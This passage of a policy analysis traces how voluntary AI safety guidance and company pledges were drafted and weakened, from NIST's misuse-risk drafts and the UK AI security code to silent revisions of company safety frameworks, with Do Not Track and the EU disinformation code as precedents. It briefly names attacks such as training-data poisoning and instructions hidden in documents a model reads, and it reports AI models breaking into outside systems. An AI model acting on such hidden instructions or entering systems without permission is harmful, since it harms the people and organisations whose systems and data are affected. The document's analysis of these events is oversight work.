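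The first draft did not use the term "marginal risk", but as one step in an assessment, developers would estimate how much a model helped a malicious actor compared with other available resources, including other models. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute used marginal risk to define the document's scope, so the guidance applies only to the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces".

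The choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Suppose 10% of untrained volunteers can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a search engine, 18% with the best existing model, and 20% with a new one. The new model adds ten percentage points over the search engine but only two over the existing model. The second draft counts existing models among the alternatives, so the new model's developer could report the smaller figure.

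This is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding the new model would prevent only the extra harm. But small increases can add up over several releases, as they could under the GPAI code's "similarly safe" exemption. If five more models each add two points, 30% of volunteers will succeed, even though no developer has added more than two points. The draft advises developers to update their estimates as conditions change, but it doesn't fix a baseline or recommend adding up the increases.

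### Open models and the rest of the supply chain

Marginal risk matters most for open models, whose developers publish the weights and cannot recall them. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the first draft as focused mainly on closed models from large technology companies. The AI Alliance argued that recommendations to monitor users or withdraw access contradicted the nature of open models.

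Schuett and colleagues also wanted open models treated separately, but more strictly. They acknowledged that openness benefits research and outside oversight, but noted that users can remove an open model's safeguards. They recommended that developers not open-source models "more capable than all existing models".

The institute did not adopt that limit. It suggested that developers consider offering a model through an online interface before publishing the weights, to learn about its effects. It recommended that developers who publish weights set up a feedback mechanism to learn of misuse, as the AI Alliance had requested, and cooperate with the platforms that host the models. Both drafts warn that developers have very few options once the weights are public.

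The second draft also has a new section on eight other groups, including cloud providers, app stores, outside evaluators and users. SIIA, BSA and the AI Alliance had asked NIST to look beyond the original developer, and BSA gave the most detailed explanation. A developer that supplies its model through another software company may not know who the final customers are, and contracts may bar the software company from looking at their data. If a customer runs the model on its own computers, the developer sees nothing. The institute therefore advised developers to account for how they distribute a model when planning their monitoring.

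The AI Alliance later wrote that NIST had adopted "many of our recommendations". The two drafts support this claim on marginal risk, open models and the supply chain, although several other organisations had made the same requests. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigns for AI safety, also praised the wider supply-chain guidance in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), and welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines.

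Groups that wanted NIST to cover more kinds of harm had less success. The first draft expressly excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's false statements). The two civil society organisations replied that people can misuse a model to discriminate, and that fake sexual images mostly target women. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) added that attackers can exploit a model's biases, and proposed specific references to privacy across all seven objectives. The institute deleted the sentence excluding these risks but added no practice for dealing with them. It also removed "deception and obfuscation" from its opening list of misuses.

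### Reporting and accountability

In NIST's first draft, the heading on incident databases covered "incidents and hazards", but the recommendations under it mentioned only misuse. Schuett and colleagues asked NIST to include near-misses explicitly, but NIST weakened the broader wording instead. The GPAI chairs' first draft had a similar mismatch over near-misses, and the chairs resolved it the same way.

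BSA had raised questions about reporting, such as what counts as an AI incident and who would know about it. The second draft still leaves developers to define the events they report, but it widens the audience by suggesting that they share verified reports with other developers as well as incident databases.

Channels for incoming reports improved more clearly. The first draft protected employees and contractors who raised concerns, and the second also recommends a formal process for concerns from the public. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) had requested a mechanism for reporting misuse after release. The safe harbour for good-faith researchers stayed almost unchanged. Researchers at Princeton CITP (2024) had praised the first draft's emphasis on access for such researchers.

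BSA wanted companies to be able to keep test results and data sources out of public transparency reports, but the second draft still recommends publishing both, adding only "when possible" for data sources. The draft now also recommends publishing evaluations carried out after release.

A less visible change affected accountability. Under the first draft, developers would regularly share information about their risk management with people independent of development and deployment who could hold the company to account, for instance by disclosing failings publicly. The second draft recommends sharing it with other developers, customers and others in the supply chain "to advance the science of AI safety". A rival lab may learn from this information but has little reason to hold the developer to account. SIIA had warned that companies might hesitate to release models if transparency exposed them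 to legal liability, and this warning may have influenced the change.

### What became of the second draft

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the legal bases the draft cited. The comment period continued until 15 March. In June, the government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

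An update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) describes the guide as a draft that was still active on 14 August 2025, five months after comments closed. This is weak evidence of progress, since an agency can leave a draft open without working on it.

### The UK code on the cyber security of AI

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a draft code of practice on protecting AI systems from attack in May 2024 and took comments until August. Such attacks include poisoning a model's training data and hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. The code was voluntary, and the government planned from the start to offer it to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for an international standard.

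The draft had 12 principles, covering matters such as staff training, supplier security, testing and updates. The government received around 120 responses, and more than four in five respondents supported each principle, so it had little reason to remove anything.

The final code of January 2025 has 13 principles, including a new one on the secure disposal of data and models. If a company sells an old server without wiping it, the buyer may find a copy of the model or of the personal data used to train it. The government also broadened the principle on modelling threats to include managing the resulting risks, and reworked one about user interactions into a principle on human responsibility for AI systems.

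The final code uses "shall" for requirements on anyone who follows the code, "should" for recommendations, and "can" or "could" for possibilities. Standards bodies use much the same convention, so the code was already close to the form ETSI needed. ETSI kept the 13 principles and the distinction between requirements and recommendations when it published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It later produced a European Standard, EN 304 223.

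The move to ETSI made the word "shall" matter more in practice. A company that claims to conform to a technical specification has to meet every applicable requirement, and a customer can write that specification into a contract. But a European Standard does not automatically become a harmonised standard, so conforming to one does not by itself create a presumption that a company complies with the AI Act.

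### Why one text gained a measure

Civil servants wrote both texts, and neither needed a company's signature, so the threat of refusing to sign cannot explain why the results differed. Part of the difference is probably that some of the engineering is more mature. Companies have been wiping disks, tracking equipment and installing security updates for decades, so an official who adds secure disposal to a list can point to known methods and roughly known costs. Telling a company to cancel a release above a certain level of misuse risk means relying on measurements that specialists still dispute.

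When NIST revised its drafts, it named the established standards for securing model weights and added a specific control, but it withdrew its advice on risk thresholds, for which methods are immature. These changes fit an explanation based on the maturity of standards and methods better than one based on a general preference for weaker text.

Red-teaming fits this explanation less well. Hiring outsiders requires no new science, and their independence is easier to check than their skill, yet the institute reduced independence to one factor among several. Cost and control are more likely reasons for that change. A company that follows the UK code spends money on protecting a product it still sells, whereas under NIST's first draft it might have had to give up the product. Companies would probably have fought harder against losing a product, even with perfect measurements.

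## Company pledges agreed without a public draft

When NIST withdrew its advice on cancelling releases, anyone could find the change by comparing the two drafts. When companies and officials negotiate a pledge in private, outsiders see only the result and can't tell which promises a company refused to make. The evidence has to come from comparing one pledge with the next, and from what the companies did afterwards.

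Companies agreed four such pledges between July 2023 and December 2026. In the Seoul pledge of 2024, they promised to set limits on risk and to stop if they could not stay within them. Several have since rewritten the documents in which they set those limits.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, and five of them are fairly concrete:

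- red-teaming by staff and independent experts for all major public releases, covering biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, models that copy themselves, and bias
- limits on which employees can reach unreleased model weights, and a programme to detect insider threats
- rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses
- watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated audio and images
- a public report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests

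Under the security pledge, companies would protect model weights as they protect their most valuable trade secrets. A company that guarded its secrets badly could therefore guard its weights equally badly and still meet the pledge. RAND's security levels don't have this weakness, because they don't depend on a company's existing practices.

The July text applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that eight more companies joined in September. That month's text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Suppose the best model on the market scored 100 on some measure of ability and a company's own best scored 60. A new model from that company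 scoring 80 would have been exempt under the July wording but covered under the September wording.

The September text was therefore stricter for companies with less advanced models than the leaders. The White House probably changed the wording because the July version would have covered few of the newcomers' models, but no draft or comment record exists to confirm this.

Neither version sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. Claims Journal (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The public reports were the main way to check compliance, and each company wrote its own.

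### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024

The UK and South Korean governments announced the next pledge at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including most of the 2023 group as well as Mistral, Naver, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). Four more joined later.

The companies repeated several of the 2023 promises, such as red-teaming and protecting weights. They also promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

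Each company would set its own thresholds in a safety framework, which it promised to publish before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It would also explain how, if at all, outsiders were involved in its process. The governments appointed no one to judge whether a framework was good enough or whether a company had followed it.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Trump. The commitment followed the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents in which AI models had entered outside systems. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed an earlier pledge in 2023, did not sign this one.

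Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan. Companies will adopt internal controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models and give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into technical systems. They will also arrange outside evaluations and have an independent board committee review progress reports on the controls.

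The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also told reporters that it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models, although the pledge relies on outside evaluators.

The board committee is a more definite check than anything in the 2023 text, but it depends on reports that the company's own managers write. If the committee reads only a reassuring summary, it can't tell what the summary omits, and a regulator who receives such a summary has the same problem.

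LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the companies and the White House's AI task force later agreed deadlines. Companies should have internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. Nobody has announced a penalty for missing these deadlines. A company could meet the partnership deadline by signing a contract with an evaluator that has not yet tested anything.

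Reactions differed over whether self-regulation was enough. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions open, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

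Pascal's objection is stronger against the pledges' enforcement than against their content. Measures such as outside evaluation and board oversight are sensible, and most would look much the same in a law, but a law would also specify the consequences for a company that ignored them.

### The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026

Negotiations on the fourth pledge began about two months earlier, when King Charles III invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on UK-US relations, drafted ten principles. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

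Developers promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that stay under human control. Other principles concern prudence, fairness, human dignity and the environment. An engineer could not test a model against these aims without first deciding what they require. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding they are.

The King said the talks had involved "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". In a public process, the successive drafts would probably show what the parties disagreed about. Because no draft was published in this case, a general principle could be what everyone wanted from the start or what remained after someone objected to a specific one.

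### The four pledges compared

| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 | Dumfries House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-teaming for major releases | Risk assessments and red-teaming | Monitoring of capabilities and alignment | Models "safe" by design |
| Security | Limited access to weights; insider-threat programme | Protection of unreleased weights | Controls to stop models hacking other systems | None reported |
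| Thresholds for stopping | None | Each company sets its own | None reported | None reported |
| Outside audit | Experts help with red-teaming | Companies explain any outside involvement | Outside evaluation, plus a board committee | None reported |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant model | A published safety framework | None reported | Transparency as a general aim |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all four pledges, and Meta signed at least the first three. The 2026 pledges do not cancel the earlier ones, so the Seoul promise still applies to its signatories even though the Joint Commitment contains no threshold. Whether that promise still has much force depends on the companies' own frameworks.

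### From Seoul to the companies' own frameworks

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that twelve developers published frameworks after the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI already had early versions in 2023, so the summit did not prompt those. The documents have different names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but each defines dangerous capabilities, sets out tests for them and states what happens if a model has them.

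A company can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. Louis Yiven Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how much a reader could learn about each rewrite from the company's own description. The following examples come from that study.

| Revision | Earlier wording | Later wording | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Pause scaling or delay release if safety procedures fall behind | Act promptly to reduce the risk until safeguards are ready | Did not mention it |
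| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay as needed, but only while Anthropic has a significant lead | Announced it |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Did not mention it |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI progress well above 2020–2024 rates, for example twice as fast | AI progress well above "historical rates" | Called its definitions "sharpened" |
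| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | Announced it |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | Dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK | Risk criteria without that number | Published no account |

Google DeepMind and xAI both removed a number, as the GPAI chairs did when they dropped the KPIs. An outsider could argue about whether AI progress had doubled since 2024, but would find it harder to show that progress has become much faster than "historical rates" when the company hasn't chosen a period to compare against.

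### How Zhu measured silent revision

Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and nine related documents, along with every changelog, announcement or redline (a copy with all edits marked) that the companies published. Seven developers had at least two labelled versions. Zhu traced each commitment through twelve of their revisions, producing 710 rows of data.

A commitment was any statement in which the company bound itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may". The coding had three steps:

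1. **Find what happened to the commitment.** Zhu classed it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated to another document or added. A commitment that became both stronger and weaker counted as weakened.
2. **Decide whether the change was material.** It had to affect the scope, the threshold or trigger, who acts, the strength of the obligation, what the company discloses or the consequence of a result.
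3. **Check the company's own account.** A change was announced if a reader of that account alone would learn what had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account identified only the kind of commitment affected, and silent if the account did not identify even that.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version counts partially announced changes as silent, while the lenient version does not. If a company makes ten material changes, announces four in full, announces three in part and omits three, its strict rate is 60% and its lenient rate is 30%.

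An Anthropic Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. Zhu accepted the other 466 after a check of 45 of them led to one correction. The model then coded all 710 rows three more times without access to the earlier codes. Zhu re-read the 249 rows on which any repeat disagreed, had fresh copies of the model code them again, and settled the remaining differences. Finally, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows.

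### What the study found

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company. xAI made the other four and published no account for them. The eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent under the strict version and 30% under the lenient one. About a third of the changes were silent only under the strict version, because the company mentioned the kind of commitment but didn't say what had changed.

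Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Including them, those 230 changes make up just under half of all material changes. The 75% is still informative because adding commitments such as writing a report doesn't make up for losing stronger ones, such as a promise to stop.

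Companies also seem to have described weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Under the strict version, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient version, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily explain, so companies seem to have mentioned the affected topic about equally often in both cases.

Anthropic explained its move to version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words and openly defended ending the unilateral pause. By the strict count, however, it left 58 of the 86 material changes unmentioned. For example, Anthropic did not say that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

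Companies can also change a document without giving it a new version number. They replaced nine files under the same label or web address, and two of the replacements made material changes.

Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps in changelogs. The people who write a changelog may know only about the changes they meant to make, which would explain the gaps but not why weakenings are left out more often. Alternatively, organisations may advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. The second explanation fits the strict figures better, though Zhu draws no conclusion about anyone's motives.

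### How far to trust the figures

The two additional models agreed closely with Zhu's codes on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. They scored between 0.92 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On whether the company had announced the change, they scored only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote.

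Zhu was the only human to code the data independently, and also designed the rules and settled the disputes. The additional coders were all Claude models, which may share blind spots and whose developer is one of the companies in the study. Zhu published the texts and codes so others can check them.

The test comparing weakenings with strengthenings also treats every change as independent, although dozens of changes come from the same revision and the same authors. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, which helps, but eight is a small number. There is also no comparison with other industries, so 64% could be normal for voluntary standards.

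### The July 2026 report on weakened pledges

WBUR's radio story *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which NPR stations carried, was about a different study, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, which campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk, used public documents and a survey to gather evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas.

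The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. They called this a moving goalpost. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. Its grades for safety frameworks alone ranged from B- to F.

Z.ai and Mistral both promised at Seoul to publish a framework. According to the index, Z.ai had not published one, and the institute recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

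The grades are less precise than Zhu's counts. Reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute published only averages. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that several reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalised open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls.

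Anyone can check the finding about pauses against the documents, so it doesn't depend on the grades. The old and new wording that Zhu quotes supports it clearly for Anthropic but less clearly for Meta, whose new framework still rules out releasing a high-risk model unless strong evidence shows that safeguards have reduced the risk. Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, said companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", which is too strong a description of Meta's text.

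Meta also rose from sixth to fourth place in the index. A company can improve its score by adding enough smaller promises, even if it loosens its most important one.

### The companies' case for revising

Anthropic defended version 3.0 of its policy as a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable". It wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher risk levels, and to set out separately the risks that the industry would have to address together.

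The argument has some force. If a careful lab pauses and its rivals don't, the danger may arrive almost as soon, but with the careful lab no longer in the lead. A company that expects to break a promise also does better to change it openly beforehand than to ignore it later.

Other companies have made similar allowances for competitors. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Google DeepMind may consider how much its model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

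These conditions can excuse every lab at once. Suppose two labs are a few weeks apart and each finds that its new model is too dangerous. Under Anthropic's old wording, a lab without the required security would have paused by default. Under a footnote, it might lower its required safeguards, but only if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the new wording, neither lab has promised to delay, because neither has a significant lead. The promise therefore has the least effect in a close race, when both labs have the most reason to skimp on safety.

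Anthropic answers that such a problem needs an agreement among all developers, which may well be right. The Joint Commitment brought six of the leading developers together seven months after version 3.0, but none of its four reported points is a shared condition for stopping.

Some of the smaller revisions are better justified. Microsoft now discusses possible improvements to its framework at least every twelve months instead of every six, a change it said was made to align with its regulatory obligations. Early frameworks also contained untested methods, and a company that learns from its evaluations should be able to replace a poor test with a better one. But readers can judge whether a revision improves or weakens a framework only if they know what changed.

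### Making revisions visible

Two sets of rules now require companies to explain changes to their safety frameworks. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under the GPAI code, each update a signatory sends to the AI Office must include a changelog describing how and why the framework changed.

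Zhu argues that neither rule goes far enough, because a company can justify a revision without listing every change in it. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the California law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, but they give no sign of improvement.

Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. A redline would be enough. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline showed all five material changes, while its written summaries left two of them at least partly unexplained. But a redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise, so readers have to work out which changes matter. Publishing a list with the redline would address both problems with little extra work, because the company has to compare the versions anyway.

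Microsoft went further with one of its texts and published a draft. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the "Humanist AI Code of Conduct" of September 2026 runs to 37 pages. Microsoft intends it to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide the development of its models from 2027.

Microsoft still decides alone which comments to accept, and it has a poor record of describing its own changes. Its account of the 2026 revision of its safety framework listed six items for 21 material changes and fully identified only three of the changes, the worst result in Zhu's study. If it describes the changes to its code of conduct as poorly, readers can at least compare the September draft with the final version.

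## Earlier precedents: Do Not Track, disinformation and European AI standards

Companies, campaigners and officials were negotiating voluntary technical rules long before the AI codes. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, spent more than seven years on Do Not Track, a way for people to ask companies not to follow them from site to site. In 2018, platforms and advertisers wrote the EU's code on disinformation, which the GPAI chairs named as a source in their first draft. The European committee on AI standards is still working on its standard for risk management, more than three years after the Commission requested it.

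### How Do Not Track was meant to work

When someone opens a news page, the browser usually contacts several companies besides the publisher, such as advertising networks. If the reader has turned on Do Not Track, the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to each request. The signal doesn't block anything, so it protects the reader only if the companies that receive it change what they do.

W3C's working group first met in September 2011 and planned two documents. One would define the Do Not Track signal and the replies a site could send, and the other would set out what a company had to do when it received the signal. The *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* called the two "necessarily linked and aligned". It allowed the signal document to move to the final stages of approval only with consensus on the compliance document. Otherwise, people might have turned on an official privacy setting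 that no company had to respect.

The group included browser makers, advertisers, privacy advocates and academics. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), an industry body with its own opt-out scheme, said it expected to add browser signals to that scheme within nine months.

### The dispute over the default

Microsoft then decided to turn on Do Not Track by default in Internet Explorer 10. In June 2012, the working group agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default. The new draft required a user's "explicit consent", according to a press report that Lizar forwarded to the group's mailing list. Microsoft's *To Track or Not to Track?* (2012) defended the default and replied that W3C had not made a final decision.

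The DAA announced that its members did not have to honour a Do Not Track signal that the browser sent by default. "Machine-driven do not track does not represent user choice", it argued, according to Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track*. Microsoft later dropped the default so that websites could not dismiss the signal as the browser maker's choice.

The DAA's argument has some merit. A site can't tell whether a default signal reflects what the user wants, and W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) gives the same reason for leaving the signal off. But leaving it off is also a default, and someone who has never opened the settings menu hasn't chosen to accept tracking either.

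The default also determined how much the industry would give up by keeping its promise. W3C's *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013), written by the co-chairs Matthias Schunter and Peter Swire, reports that fewer than two million people, less than 1% of the US population, had used the DAA's own opt-out by April 2013. It also reports that by July, members of another trade body, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, were receiving the Do Not Track signal from 20–25% of their users. The bureau's general counsel, Mike Zaneis, expected the share to approach 50% soon. He told the group that the industry's earlier position, to treat the signal as an opt-out, was "no longer tenable".

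The advertising industry had been willing to honour the Do Not Track signal while it expected few people to send it. For a network with 100 million users, an opt-out rate of 25% rather than 1% would affect 25 million people instead of one million.

### What counts as tracking

On 21 September 2011, as the group began its work, someone asked in its list of issues what tracking meant. According to W3C's *ISSUE-5* (2011), some members thought it included everything a site recorded about its own visitors, while others thought it meant following a person from one company's site to another's.

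In June 2013, Swire circulated a draft that defined tracking broadly and listed permitted uses. The DAA and its allies proposed a narrower definition, which covered only the web addresses a person had visited. Under that definition, a company could delete the addresses and keep a score based on them, such as a high score for interest in buying a car. It could link the score to the person's cookie, a small file that identifies the browser, and use the score to choose advertisements.

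Suppose a man with Do Not Track turned on reads about knee surgery on three unrelated news sites that all use the same advertising network.

| Text | What the network could do |
|---|---|
| Swire's draft, June 2013 | Keep data about the visits only for permitted uses or with his consent |
| Advertisers' proposal, June 2013 | Delete the addresses, keep a score for "knee surgery" and show him advertisements for clinics |
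| Final compliance document, 2019 | Keep identifiable data only with his consent or for billing, security, debugging or limiting how often he sees an advertisement |
| Final signal document, 2019 | Anything the law allows, as long as it reports its practice correctly |

The advertisers described their proposal as data hygiene, and it would have given some protection, because a thief or government agency that obtained the network's database would have found scores instead of a list of articles. But a score for knee surgery reveals much the same thing about the man as the list does. Justin Brookman of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected at the time that the sensitive information was the content of the pages, not their technical addresses.

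On 15 July 2013, the co-chairs chose the June draft as the basis for further work. W3C's *Establishing the Meaning of Do Not Track* quotes their finding that the advertisers' proposal was "at odds with our chartered aims and the weight of group consensus".

### The advertisers leave

The DAA withdrew on 17 September 2013. In the withdrawal letter, Mastria (2013) complained that after two years the group had not agreed on the harm it wanted to prevent, the meaning of tracking, limits on unique identifiers or the effect of a user's choice. Mastria accused Swire of ignoring W3C's procedures and argued that the consortium was suited to technical questions but "not complex public policy matters".

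The DAA's complaint about progress was accurate, but its proposal had helped prolong the dispute. The criticism of the process is harder to dismiss because it came from both sides. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford, had already resigned, complaining of "the absence of process".

The group then polled its members. According to MediaPost, only 22 of 43 respondents wanted to continue, and 26 opposed the leaders' plan for doing so. Another option was to finish the signal first and return to the harder questions later. According to a report on the website of Consumer Watchdog, whose privacy director was a member of the group, 18 supported this option and 24 opposed it.

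In December 2013, the chairs settled the definition by choosing the option with the weakest objections. Brookman (2013), by then a co-chair, explained that the signal was not meant to stop a site from collecting data about its own visitors. The final definition covers data about a person's activity "across multiple distinct contexts", meaning sites that different companies control.

### A signal without an accepted duty

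The remaining members did produce a compliance document. In April 2016 it became a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which W3C invites companies to try out a specification. But few companies followed it, and W3C's *Tracking Protection Working Group Charter* (2016) refocused the group on the signal from January 2017. The group no longer planned to prescribe how websites should respect a user's preference. It had adopted much the same order of work that most respondents had rejected in 2013.

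W3C closed the Do Not Track group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", as Jia (2019) told members. It published the group's two documents as notes, which are not W3C standards. One of them, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), cites too little adoption and few signs of planned support.

The signal document specifies what a browser must send, how a site can reply and where the site should publish its tracking status, but it does not require the site to stop tracking. One permitted reply is "D", for disregarding the signal, so a site can follow the document while ignoring every user's request. The compliance document requires more, but only of companies that claim to follow it.

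Separating the two documents let the group complete the technical work despite the dispute, but also made it easy to drop the part that would have cost companies money. The charter linked the documents to prevent this. But it couldn't make the advertisers stay, and no law required them to honour the signal after they left.

### The disinformation code of 2018

The European Commission convened a forum in 2018 to write a code against online disinformation. A working group of large platforms and advertising associations drafted the text, so the companies wrote the commitments they would have to keep. Representatives of the media, academia and civil society sat on a separate Sounding Board, which only gave advice, according to the Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020).

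In the *EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*, signatories "recognise their role in contributing to solutions". According to the European Commission, the code contained 15 commitments under five headings: advertising placements, political advertising, the integrity of services, support for consumers, and support for researchers.

The Sounding Board (2018) published its opinion on the same day as the code. It found "no measurable objectives or KPIs", no way to monitor progress and no means of enforcement, and concluded that the text did not amount to self-regulation. The criticism of the missing indicators was well founded, because without them nobody can show that a platform has broken a promise to help people recognise false news, even if it only adds one information page.

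### Indicators and a law

Signatories agreed on a stronger code in June 2022, with 44 commitments divided into 128 measures. Platforms had to describe what they had done under each measure they signed up to. For many measures, they also had to supply figures, often for each EU country. Large platforms report twice a year.

The indicators came almost four years after the Sounding Board had asked for them. By then, EU legislators had reached a political agreement on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which would require very large platforms to assess their risks. Platforms could expect the code to help them comply, and the Commission could expect to use the figures. The 2018 drafters had no such law. The GPAI chairs worked under a law from the start but still removed their KPIs.

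The code formally took effect as a code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July 2025. The European Commission now calls it a "significant and meaningful benchmark" for compliance. The DSA also requires independent auditors to check whether very large platforms keep their commitments under such codes.

### Which platforms withdrew from what

Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Facebook, TikTok harden EU commitment to tackle disinformation* (2025). Other signatories stayed but signed up to fewer measures when they renewed their commitments in early 2025, a few months before the code became part of the DSA system. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* puts the overall reduction at 31%. The organisation's table, *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025), labels its figures "commitments", but they must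 refer to measures, because the code has only 44 commitments.

| Service | Measures in 2022 | Measures in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 34 | −55% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 48 | −52% |
| Google Advertising | 79 | 42 | −47% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
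| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |

Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn and Bing, withdrew from all the fact-checking measures, arguing that they were not proportionate. Meta kept its fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram but hinted that this might change. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact checking commitments* reports a planned move to "community notes", in which users add context to posts. The platforms also cut measures on political advertising and access for researchers.

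The approaching audits are one plausible reason for these cuts. Breaking a promise under a purely voluntary code mainly caused embarrassment, but with auditors due to check compliance, companies had more reason to sign only what they were sure to do. The timing fits, but US politics had also changed that winter, and Meta's chief executive had announced a retreat from fact-checking just before the renewal. The explanations Democracy Reporting International collected from the platforms were too vague to separate the two causes.

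A count also gives every measure equal weight, but withdrawing from all the measures on fact-checking may matter more than withdrawing from the same number spread across several subjects.

### What the indicators revealed

The reports gave outsiders material to check. The European Digital Media Observatory used them in *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) to assess seven services over the first half of 2024. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) reviewed the platforms one by one in *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025). In its announcement, *Report released* (2025), the network complained that some platforms had ignored commitments for years and were now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories.

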